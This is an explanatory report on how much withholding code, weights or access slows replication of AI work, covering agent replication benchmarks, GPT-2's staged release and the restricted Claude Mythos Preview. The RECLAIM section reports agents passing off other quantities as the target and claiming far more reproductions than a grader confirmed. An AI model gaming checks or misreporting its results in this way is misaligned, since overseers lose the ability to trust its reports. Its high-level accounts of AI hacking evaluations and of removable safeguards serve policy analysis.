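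The best agent tested in 2025 scored 21.0%. People with or studying for a PhD in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work on three of the papers. These scores are average shares of the checklist, so 21.0% doesn't mean the agent replicated a fifth of the papers. An agent could get a score like that by writing a fair amount of the required code, without matching a single result.

Websites that collect benchmark scores list much higher PaperBench scores for 2026 models, including 63.5% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and 93.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, but these may not be comparable with the 21.0%. The Kimi score appears to be for Code-Dev, a cheaper variant of PaperBench that checks only whether the agent wrote the required code and never runs it. The Qwen score may be too. A Code-Dev score of 93.0% would be strong evidence that agents can write the code, but it would not show whether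 the code reproduces the papers' results.

### RECLAIM: one result from each of 100 papers

PaperBench withholds code from every paper, so it can't show how much the code would have helped. *RECLAIM*, published in September 2026, compares papers according to what their authors released. Salunkhe and colleagues, at the University of Illinois, sampled 1,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading machine-learning conference, and selected 100:

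- For 34 papers, the authors had released code, data and weights, so an agent only had to run the experiment.
- For 33 papers, the weights were missing, so the agent had to train the model first.
- For 33 papers, the code was missing, so the agent had to write it from the paper.

The researchers excluded papers whose data outsiders couldn't get. For each remaining paper, they chose one target result in advance, from the experiment that needed the fewest resources while still supporting the paper's main claim. For example, the target for a paper on adapting an image-recognition model was 79.42% accuracy on a collection of satellite photographs. Unless a paper stated its own tolerance, an agent had to come within 5% of the target, which here would mean between about 75.4% and 83.4%. For some other papers, the agent only had to beat a baseline or pass a threshold.

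Each agent received the paper's source text, any supplement, links to anything the authors had released, and the target number. It had to work out which settings produced that number. It could use an H100, a high-end Nvidia processor, for up to 8, 32 or 96 hours, depending on the size of the experiment.

Because the agents had the target, they could have cheated by copying it. A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 5, therefore traced every reported number back to the command that produced it and scored each run from 0 to 10, with 8 or more counting as a reproduction. The grader gave 55 runs a zero for breaches such as passing off some other quantity as the target. Three people also scored the runs without seeing the grader's marks and mostly agreed with it about which runs had succeeded (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

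The table gives the share of papers that each agent reproduced.

| Agent | Code, data and weights released | No weights | No code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 26% | 27% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | 15% | 18% | 6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% |
| All four together | 23% | 22% | 10% |

Every agent did worst on the 33 papers without code, where the highest success rate was 15% (5 papers). The four agents had 13 successes in total on these papers, so someone who tried all four would still have failed on at least 20.

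The average run cost $12.21, and total spending was $66 per confirmed reproduction. For papers without code, the figure would be roughly $120 if those runs cost about as much as the others. An outsider could afford many more attempts at that price, but *RECLAIM* doesn't show whether they would help, because each agent tried each paper only once. An agent that failed to reproduce a paper may keep failing on further attempts.

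### How the agents failed

Unsuccessful attempts used 29% of their processor time allowance on average, so most of them stopped with plenty left. On the 12 papers with the largest allowance, the agents used only 6.2% of it and succeeded once in 48 attempts.

Salunkhe and colleagues had a language model assign each run to one of nine outcomes. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 runs, was to implement the paper's method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In 38 of these 63 runs, the paper had no released code.

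Suppose a paper compares a new training method with a standard one and reports results for both. A careful agent would first run the standard method and check whether it got the published figure. If it didn't, something would be wrong with its data or its scoring, and it could look for the error before trying the new method. An agent that skips this step gets one wrong number at the end, and the mistake could be anywhere. The successful agents that had to rebuild a method made such checks before spending much processor time.

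Most of the other failures fell into five groups:

- In 76 runs, the agent ran the right experiment faithfully but missed the target.
- In 46, it ran the wrong experiment.
- In 38, it measured the wrong file or model among those the authors had released.
- In 31, it failed before producing any number.
- In 24, it couldn't install or build the software.

These counts help separate the two questions. An agent that reached the target, or ran a faithful experiment and narrowly missed it, had at least built the right thing. The table below combines the published counts, which may be off by one because the grader and the model that sorted the runs disagreed about one success.

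| What the authors released | Runs | Faithful experiment | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 136 | 55 (40%) | 31 (23%) |
| No weights | 132 | 66 (50%) | 29 (22%) |
| No code | 132 | 28 (21%) | 13 (10%) |

Without code, the agents were less than half as likely to run a faithful experiment as when only the weights were missing. When they did run one, they reached the target about as often, in 13 of 28 cases without code and 29 of 66 with only the weights missing. On these figures, the missing code mainly made it harder for the agents to turn the paper into the right experiment.

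A rebuilt program with a hidden error might belong in either the unchecked group or the group that missed the target, so the division is imprecise. But few of the runs without code failed for lack of a program. Ten never launched an experiment, and at most 21 others failed during installation, stopped before producing a number or had no label. In the remaining three-quarters or so, the agent seems to have written a program that ran.

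The agents also judged their own success poorly. They claimed 128 reproductions, but the grader found 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 when the grader found 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 when the grader found 27. Anyone relying on an agent to rebuild a withheld program would therefore have to check the result independently, which takes some of the skill the agent was supposed to replace.

The two best agents were less likely than the two weakest to leave a rebuilt method unchecked, though no less likely to measure the wrong file. They also achieved at least partial results much more often. On papers without weights, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 22 of 33 cases, compared with 9 for MiniMax-M2.7.

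### Weaknesses in the comparison

*RECLAIM* left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so its rates are probably lower than the best agents available in 2026 would have achieved. It also had no human baseline. For the 76 faithful experiments that missed their targets, nobody knows whether the cause was a subtle error by the agent, the hardware, random variation or a mistake in the paper.

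The researchers did not assign papers to the three groups at random, which is a more serious problem for the comparison. Authors who don't release code may also write vaguer papers or do more complicated work. The papers without code certainly had larger experiments, which needed an estimated 630 processor hours in total, compared with 143 for the papers with everything released. They also included 8 of the 12 papers with the largest allowance.

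Size doesn't explain the whole gap, however. With those 12 papers left out, the agents still succeeded about twice as often without weights (24% or 25% of attempts) as without code (12% or 13%). There may also be a bias in the opposite direction, because the agents' developers could have trained them on the authors' released code, which would have made the papers with code easier.

The difference between the papers with everything released and those without weights is much less certain. Only DeepSeek-V4-Flash did clearly better with the weights, at 41% compared with 27% without them. A standard statistical test doesn't find that difference significant, though it does for the difference between 41% and the 12% for papers without code.

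*RECLAIM*'s results apply mainly to withheld code when the data are public and training is cheap, so they don't show that weights matter less than code. The researchers excluded papers with unavailable data and limited each experiment to 96 hours of processor time, which costs $192 at their assumed price of $2 an hour. Several of the models took almost no time to train, whereas Meta's copy of GPT-3 cost millions of dollars.

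### Agents that can check their work

Agents do much better when they get feedback on whether each part is right. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, July 2026) describes a workflow that addresses the most common mistake in *RECLAIM*. The paper notes that a prompt alone doesn't reliably make an agent check whether its evidence supports the claims it is replicating. The workflow turns each claim into a separate target, such as an error below 5%, and requires recorded evidence for it, so the agent can't finish just by declaring success.

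*Replicating ML Papers with Agents* describes 12 runs of the workflow on four papers, and according to its summary, the agent matched all 158 of its recorded targets. That success rate isn't comparable with *RECLAIM*'s, because four papers are a small sample from one specialty, machine learning for scientific problems, and the runs differed in how they divided a paper into targets and how closely they matched its numbers. The experiment still suggests that some of the failures in *RECLAIM* came from poor working habits, which an outsider can correct without any of the withheld layers.

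MirrorCode (June 2026), by Adamczewski and colleagues, withholds the description as well as the code. An agent has to rebuild a whole program from its behaviour alone. It can run the original on any input and see the output, so it can test its own version at every step. According to the paper's title, AI can rebuild entire programs this way.

For ordinary software, then, being able to run a program can replace having its description and code. A company that lets customers run a program also lets them check a copy against it. This is less true of a trained model, because an agent could copy the surrounding program but would still need the weights.

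Even with such good feedback, agents tend to stop too soon. Salunkhe and colleagues report that Adamczewski and colleagues found 97.4% of the runs ended before the agent had used half its budget. The agents submitted their programs once the visible tests passed. An outsider who wants a faithful copy therefore has to supply enough tests to cover the behaviour that matters.

Biologists have rebuilt working research software with similar feedback. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight projects. In one, agents rewrote STAR, a program of more than 20,000 lines that finds where fragments of genetic material belong in a genome. On 10,000 short fragments from yeast, the new version agreed with the original in more than 99.8% of cases. In another, Claude Code and Codex took turns as developer and reviewer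 while moving about 10,000 lines of an immunology program to a different framework.

These developers had the original source code, so the projects don't test withholding, but they do suggest that program length is no longer much of an obstacle. The field report found that the work had moved from writing code to verifying it, since the agents couldn't reliably judge whether their results were scientifically correct. The biologists could check the results by running the old program beside the new one, but someone rebuilding a withheld method usually has only the few numbers in the paper to check against.

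### When the authors' code is not enough

Even with code, data and weights, the best agent in *RECLAIM* failed on 59% of the papers. Some of these failures were probably the original authors' fault. For seven papers, a setting in the released files differed from the one in the paper.

Iversen, Nasri and colleagues found in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* that such mismatches are common. They had a language model compare 100 randomly chosen papers from the same conference with any code released for them. Code was available for 87 papers, but the model could find the code behind every result it traced for only 8. It reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code or differences between what the paper described and what the program did. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged only 1.7% of them incorrect, though a larger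 share were trivial.

If a paper describes one method and its authors ran another, an agent that follows the paper exactly will get a different result. The published formula in the AlphaFold 3 paper may have been an error of this kind. The authors' code shows what they did, so it remains useful even when writing code becomes easy. Incomplete code is a poor test of the value of full disclosure. If authors released everything needed for each result, the gap between papers with and without code would probably be wider than in *RECLAIM*.

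In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, invited the public to test every paper accepted at that year's ICML. In *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face told agents to attempt an independent reproduction even if a paper had no code, data or weights. An agent that ran only a scaled-down version had to label it "toy". Hugging Face offered $20 of processor time to each of the first 750 participants who asked for it.

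The event lasted 19 days and attracted 1,221 participants. According to a summary of Abid's account for the organisers, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, they examined 2,226 papers, and an automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of them. Participants fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12%. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was false or disputed. Many other attempts were inconclusive because material was missing or the test was too small.

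These rates cover papers with and without code, so they don't measure the effect of withholding code. The share counted as reproduced falls from 51% to 12% when the test changes from one claim to the whole paper. Participants did not choose papers at random, and $20 doesn't buy a long training run.

The verdicts were sometimes inconsistent. Abid counted 242 papers on which independent teams reached conflicting results. A participant who recounted the records wrote in a Hugging Face comment that the same judge had marked 405 claims as both verified and false. In one of the commenter's examples, a mathematical claim covered values up to and including two-thirds. One participant tested two-thirds and found that the claim failed, while another tested only smaller values. An agent that picks its own tests can easily miss such errors. Abid concludes that people still need to look for faulty assumptions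 and judge how results behave over longer runs.

### What a full reproduction costs

A reproduction in *RECLAIM* was cheap partly because the researchers chose the smallest experiment that supported each claim. Reproducing a whole paper costs far more. In July 2026, SAI, a group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, reported on the 168 papers that ICML selected for oral presentation from 23,918 submissions. SAI's system reads a paper, downloads whatever code, models and data are available, runs the experiments and compares the results with the paper's claims.

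The median cost of fully reproducing one of these papers was about $8,900, and 17 papers would have cost more than $100,000 each, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese press report. Only 104 of the papers had public code. SAI completed 105 reproductions, confirming more than 40% of the claims in 34 of them and more than 80% in 8. Common problems included programs that wouldn't run, missing files, incomplete instructions and public models that had gone offline. An OpenAI researcher quoted in the report complained of exaggeration and fabrication in conference papers. If he is right, some of the missing results never existed, and no one could reproduce them even with more disclosure.

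An outsider who wants to try a method on a small problem may need only the $12 experiment, but a competitor who needs the full published performance may have to spend $8,900.

Developers can also train agents to be better at replication. Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, built a large set of replication tasks and a judge that scores each attempt, and used the scores to train an agent called Faraday. Faraday has only 27 billion weights, as many as the Qwen model that ran on a single processor in *RECLAIM*. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at replicating papers it hadn't seen in training.

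Hughes says that replication usually exposes details the paper left vague, so the agent has to form and test hypotheses about them, much as it would in original research. Faraday leaves the programming to other coding agents and, according to Hughes, takes a more scientifically principled approach than its rivals. If that kind of training also reduces the unchecked work that was so common in *RECLAIM*, withholding code will protect the typical paper less than the 2026 figures suggest. It would help least with papers like DeepSeek's, whose missing settings outsiders could find only through large trial runs.

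## GPT-2 in 2019: the weights released in stages

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is a better test of withholding weights than the replication experiments, because most of the models in those experiments were cheap to train. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and published it one size at a time over almost nine months. Two students put a replica of the full model online six months after the announcement.

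### What OpenAI held back, and why

GPT-2 comes in four sizes, all trained on text from 8 million web pages. In February OpenAI published a paper, the weights of the smallest version and the code for generating text with it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that the company withheld the larger models' weights, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse and spam.

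The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million weights. OpenAI released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version on 20 August, and the full version, with 1,558 million, on 5 November. It adopted the name "staged release" only in May, and said the purpose was to give people time to study each model and see its effects before the next release. In February, OpenAI had acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped to limit how many could do so at first.

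*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, describes how the company reached this decision. A senior employee had tried the model on a laptop in an airport, produced convincing fake news about Brexit, and posted the samples for colleagues, who became more worried. The employee also called the decision partly symbolic. Staff expected much more dangerous models within a few years and wanted researchers to get used to caution before then. They were also in a hurry because in January Google had mentioned writing long, realistic articles as an exciting use for its own model.

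### The copy that stayed private

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced on 6 June that he had trained a model as large as the full GPT-2. He planned to release it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimates that he spent 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 of his own money on the project. The final training run took about a week.

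Google supplied the computing power, which Leahy valued at about $43,000. He had almost given up because the processors Google first lent him had too little memory. When the team running Google's free research programme asked for feedback, he mentioned the problem, and they gave him a far larger machine.

The missing training code was a minor obstacle. Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI's published code was about 80% of what he needed, and he wrote the rest even though he hadn't worked with this kind of network before. Missing details about the settings and data caused more trouble. The paper didn't make clear how OpenAI had changed the learning rate during training, or how it had used dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Leahy also had to guess how OpenAI had joined separate texts together.

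Leahy's copy was much weaker than the original. Rowan Zellers, a University of Washington researcher who had led work on a similar model called Grover, thought Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little data and probably missed some important settings. Six years later, the ByteDance and Tsinghua team that followed DeepSeek's incomplete recipe also got a program that ran but performed poorly.

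Leahy decided against release a week after his announcement, following two calls. In the first, Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, explained how propagandists might use such a model, which left Leahy less sure of his plan but still intending to release. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of very advanced AI, argued that this model would do little harm, but that it mattered more for developers of dangerous future systems to feel free to take their time. Leahy agreed at once, because he didn't want to be remembered as the first person to break such a norm. In a follow-up post, *Addendum*, he wrote that releasing his weaker model would still have had some effect and would have undermined his message.

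OpenAI's secrecy had helped attract him. He told Shevlane that it made GPT-2 seem mysterious and a little frightening, and so more exciting to copy. This is the attention hazard Bostrom describes, and it applied even though OpenAI was withholding weights rather than an idea.

### The copy that anyone could download

On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released a replica of the full model. According to *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted the training code for Grover and kept most of its settings. Zellers's team had published that code in late May, so the version the students released took them three months at most.

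The students had the most difficulty with the data. The GPT-2 paper explained where the text came from but said little about how OpenAI had cleaned it, so they devised their own filters. They tried several times to reach the paper's authors about details of the model and how to evaluate it, but failed. Despite the differences, their model had a similar perplexity to GPT-2 on most test texts. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word. Shevlane ranks their model slightly below the full GPT-2 and above the 774-million-parameter version.

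The students estimated that one training run cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. They had used $500,000 worth in all, again free from Google, but Gokaslan said most of it was wasted. They trained ten models with small variations, and the first was the best. He thought someone willing to wait more than a month for a single run could have done it for under $10,000. Willison (2024) reported that a program by Karpathy could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20.

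Google had a commercial motive for giving the students computing time. Gokaslan told Shevlane that for a time such models were much easier to train on Google's chips than on Nvidia's, and that Google wanted published research to demonstrate this. Anyone who built on that research would then have to rent the same chips. The manager who arranged the computing time asked the students to release the model quietly, because Leahy's announcement had drawn too much notice. The $50,000 cost would have stopped most students, but Google was willing to pay it.

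### How much time each layer bought

The Grover team's work is probably the best indication of how long a capable group needed to match GPT-2. The team began in April and finished in late May, about 15 weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Its largest model was about the size of the full GPT-2 and was better at producing fake news, the task it was designed for, so it was an equivalent of GPT-2 rather than a replication. Leahy worked over the same two months and got a poorer result.

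The first public copy came 27 weeks after the announcement. For about 12 of those weeks, at least one outside team had a comparable model and chose not to publish it. There were probably other such teams, since OpenAI reported in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. So technical obstacles account for a little over half of the delay, and other people's restraint accounts for the rest.

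| Layer | OpenAI's choice in February | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Published in part | Took up some of Leahy's 200 hours, and cost almost nothing once Grover's code was public |
| Settings | Published in part | Probably weakened Leahy's copy |
| Data | Withheld but briefly described | Forced both projects to rebuild the collection, and probably weakened Leahy's copy |
| Weights | Withheld except for the smallest model | Cost about $50,000 in computing to replace, and kept people who could only download a model waiting 27 weeks |

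These effects overlap, so they can't be added together, and nobody separately recorded how long the data took. Shevlane estimates that a malicious person had to wait four to seven months before they could download a comparable model. The lower figure may reflect Grover, because Zellers sent the largest version to researchers who emailed him, after doing little more than searching for their names online. The higher figure fits the September release of CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion weights from the software company Salesforce.

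OpenAI gained almost nothing by withholding the weights for the last 11 weeks, because the students' copy was already online. OpenAI explains in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it kept to its schedule to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

### Whether other developers cooperated

A staged release only works if everyone else with a similar model also holds back. In its six-month report on 20 August, OpenAI concluded that "coordination is difficult, but possible", and noted that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Gokaslan and Cohen released theirs two days later.

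The report was right about companies. Hugging Face trained a GPT-2 model and promised not to release a larger one before OpenAI did. AI21 Labs did the same out of respect for OpenAI's researchers, although it thought they exaggerated the danger. Nvidia released its Megatron-LM training code but withheld the weights of its 8.3-billion-parameter model. An OpenAI employee attributed that decision to fear of bad publicity. Shevlane argues that companies find it easier to hold back because their managers can block a release and they employ lawyers and policy staff who worry about the consequences. Universities have little power to stop a researcher from publishing, and they produce more than half of the papers at the main conferences.

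But there was little coordination. Neither the Grover team nor Salesforce spoke to OpenAI's policy staff before publishing. The final version of OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), says that the company was largely unable to find out how other groups' replications were going. Most of those who held back were deferring to OpenAI's judgement, and they could stop deferring at any time.

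OpenAI also gave researchers a reason to make their own copies by sharing the larger models with only four partner institutions. Zellers's group asked for access and was offered a demonstration of a model smaller than the full version, without the weights, so it built Grover. Gokaslan and Cohen had also initially wanted to study GPT-2. Wider access for researchers might have delayed the first public copy, though each extra recipient would have increased the risk of a leak. Solaiman gives an example from 2022, when somebody leaked the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion 12 days after its developer began offering access through a hosted service.

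Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release wasn't particularly useful because others could replicate the work so easily, though it might set a precedent (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). Leahy, who had withheld his own copy, later co-founded EleutherAI, which argued in *Why Release a Large Language Model* that the most dangerous 1% of actors probably cause more than 99% of the damage, and that well-funded groups can get such models anyway.

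If harm is that concentrated, the objection is hard to answer, because the staged release delayed a group with $50,000 and a few competent programmers by only a couple of months. Solaiman and colleagues expected it to hinder mainly people of low or moderate skill. It did hinder them for about six months, longer than the critics conceded but short of the nine months OpenAI had chosen.

### Whether withholding hurt the defence

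Cohen made a different objection. He told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best available tools for detecting the text they generated. Zellers's results supported him, since the largest Grover model could recognise text from Grover models with 92% accuracy.

OpenAI's own tests contradict part of this. Its best detector used RoBERTa, a publicly available model that analyses text but doesn't generate it. This detector recognised GPT-2's writing better than detectors based on GPT-2 models of the same size. It did need samples from the larger models, since a detector trained only on the small model's writing did worse on the large model's. But OpenAI had published samples from all four sizes in May, about 250,000 for each combination of model and settings, so researchers could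 train a detector without the withheld weights.

They could not use those samples to prepare for an adversary who changed the model's writing style. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one simple detector fell to 76%. Accuracy also depended on the method of choosing among likely next words, which Zellers's group had wanted to vary but couldn't through the demonstration. Cohen was right that some defensive research required the weights.

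It is less clear that the defensive research would have protected anyone. OpenAI's best detector was about 95% accurate on a test with equal numbers of human and machine texts. If it misjudged both kinds of text equally often, a website that received a million human-written posts would wrongly flag 50,000 of them. OpenAI thought a detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy to be usable. Shevlane adds that websites would have to pay for detectors and users would have to accept them, and Zellers agreed that platforms would have to adopt them. On the evidence from 2019, withholding slowed some defensive work, but nobody showed that this left the public less protected.

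### What the lack of misuse means

By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Its staff had watched websites and anonymous forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, especially for spam and phishing, but no malicious code and no sign that anyone was carrying out a plan. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of the announcement prompted these discussions, which had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning.

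OpenAI warned that its monitoring could not detect everything. Criminal groups and governments don't usually plan operations on public forums, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The monitoring was therefore most informative about the less skilled people whom the staged release was meant to hinder.

Even for them, the finding can't show that withholding worked. Until 20 August the public had only the two smallest models, so the absence of misuse up to then reveals little about the full model. After the students released a comparable model, OpenAI had 11 weeks to watch how people used it, which is a short time to build and run a disinformation campaign.

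The absence of misuse could also mean that GPT-2 wasn't very useful to abusers. Solaiman and colleagues note that such models still needed a lot of human supervision to produce consistently convincing messages. Misuse was possible, since OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. But the largest model added little to what was already public. In a Cornell University survey, readers rated the credibility of its news stories 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI cited the small increase as a reason to release the full model. It is also a reason to doubt that the final stage of withholding prevented much harm.

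## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: weights and access withheld

OpenAI published all of GPT-2's weights within nine months. Anthropic has never published the weights of its main Claude models, but normally anyone can pay to use the models. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it withheld general access too and let only about 50 organisations use the model. OpenAI began selling a similar model 16 days later, but by mid-October the best model with weights anyone could download had probably still not caught up with Mythos Preview.

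### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use Mythos Preview for defensive security work, such as searching their own programs for flaws, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. They accessed it through Anthropic's service or a cloud provider's, so none needed a copy of the weights. Anthropic said it had no plans to make the model generally available.

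Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at hacking. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

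Anthropic also withheld the details of flaws that nobody had fixed yet. For many of these it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash doesn't reveal the document, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the same text in April.

Anthropic attributed Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general ability in programming and reasoning, and warned that such capabilities would soon spread. It restricted access to give defenders time to fix their software first. Simon Willison accepted this argument on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). AlgeriaTech's *A Model Too Capable to Ship Openly* (2026) says Anthropic expected other laboratories to catch up in 6 to 18 months, but the announcement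 gives no figure.

### OpenAI's equivalent

The best public measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In one of its tests of a complete attack, The Last Ones, a model starts with access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

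AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulated network attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next-best model. The network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

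OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in AISI's first tests, GPT-5.5 finished the simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts. On short expert-level tasks, it succeeded 71.4% of the time, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. By May, it had finished the simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

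Anthropic's model had improved in the meantime. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in the May tests and became the first model to finish a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview, which GPT-5.5 roughly matched, from the stronger one that the Glasswing partners received in April. Ten attempts are too few to show how large the difference was, because two models that each succeed 45% of the time would still differ by at least three successes, as in 6 against 3, about a quarter of the time.

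The replication time for a rival's equivalent was therefore about 16 days, or four weeks if the first public sign was the accidental leak of 26 March mentioned in Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026). Nobody develops such a model in 16 days, so OpenAI must have been developing its own well before the announcement, and it didn't need anything that Anthropic was withholding. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, every leading developer will produce models with this ability, even without aiming for it.

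Willison (2026) pointed out on 30 April that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos but generally available. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public, whereas OpenAI relied on controlling what users did with GPT-5.5. OpenAI could monitor an attacker's account, block its requests or close it, so the attacker was still worse off than one who had the weights.

Anthropic later moved towards the same approach. According to mythos.one, a website about the model, Anthropic released one model under two names on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, but it passed risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to the weaker Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 remained restricted. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* describes the same division for their successors in September. On 6 October Anthropic opened three tiers of access for which security professionals could apply. The public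 therefore waited nine weeks after the announcement for a Mythos-class model, and access to its full hacking ability was still limited after six months.

### How far behind the downloadable models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) points out that a developer loses all of these controls once outsiders can download the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much, because people with the weights can often undo that training easily.

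AISI measures the lag by finding the earlier closed model that performed about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026. On short tasks it matched Opus 4.6, from February, so the lag was four months. On the simulated attacks it matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse than GLM-5.2 on the simulated attacks.

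The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also tested GLM-5.2 and likewise rated its hacking ability equal to that of Opus 4.6. The table compares the main estimates.

| Measurement | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tests in 2025 | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, cyber tests in July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
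| Epoch AI, general ability | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, cyber index in October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's figures suggest that the gap in hacking ability narrowed, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* supports this less. Its cyber estimate of 16 October is at the upper end of AISI's July range, and its estimate of the gap in general ability rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four months in 2026. The two organisations use different tests, so Epoch's later cyber estimate doesn't prove that the hacking gap widened again. Both put open-weight models further behind in hacking than Epoch does in general ability.

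None of these lags directly shows how long Mythos Preview would go unmatched. GLM-5.2 caught up with models released before the jump in April, and AISI warned that its result couldn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump. Kimi K3, the next candidate, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, didn't repeat it. In their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes found that it performed significantly below the latest leading models on ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in exploiting 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

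Z.ai came closer in August with GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. It beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on that test but trailed both on ExploitBench. The CyberGym result may overstate its lead over Fable 5, which passes some security requests to a weaker model, and finding a flaw is only the first part of an attack.

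On Epoch's broader index, GLM-5.3, released in August, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, in January or February, before Mythos Preview. With the same lag, a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview would be expected between early October and early November 2026. Epoch still ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in mid-October, so there was still no downloadable equivalent six months after Mythos Preview, although a closed one had arrived in about two weeks.

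Z.ai was worried enough about GLM-5.3 to delay releasing its weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models. The delay gave the partners a short head start, but it couldn't make the model's safeguards permanent. People who run the weights themselves can get around them, as CAISI found with GLM-5.2.

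### What defenders did with the time

At least one defender used the delay well. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the increase partly to better models and partly to Mozilla's improved techniques for directing them and filtering out false alarms. The number of bugs fixed doesn't measure how many attacks the fixes prevented.

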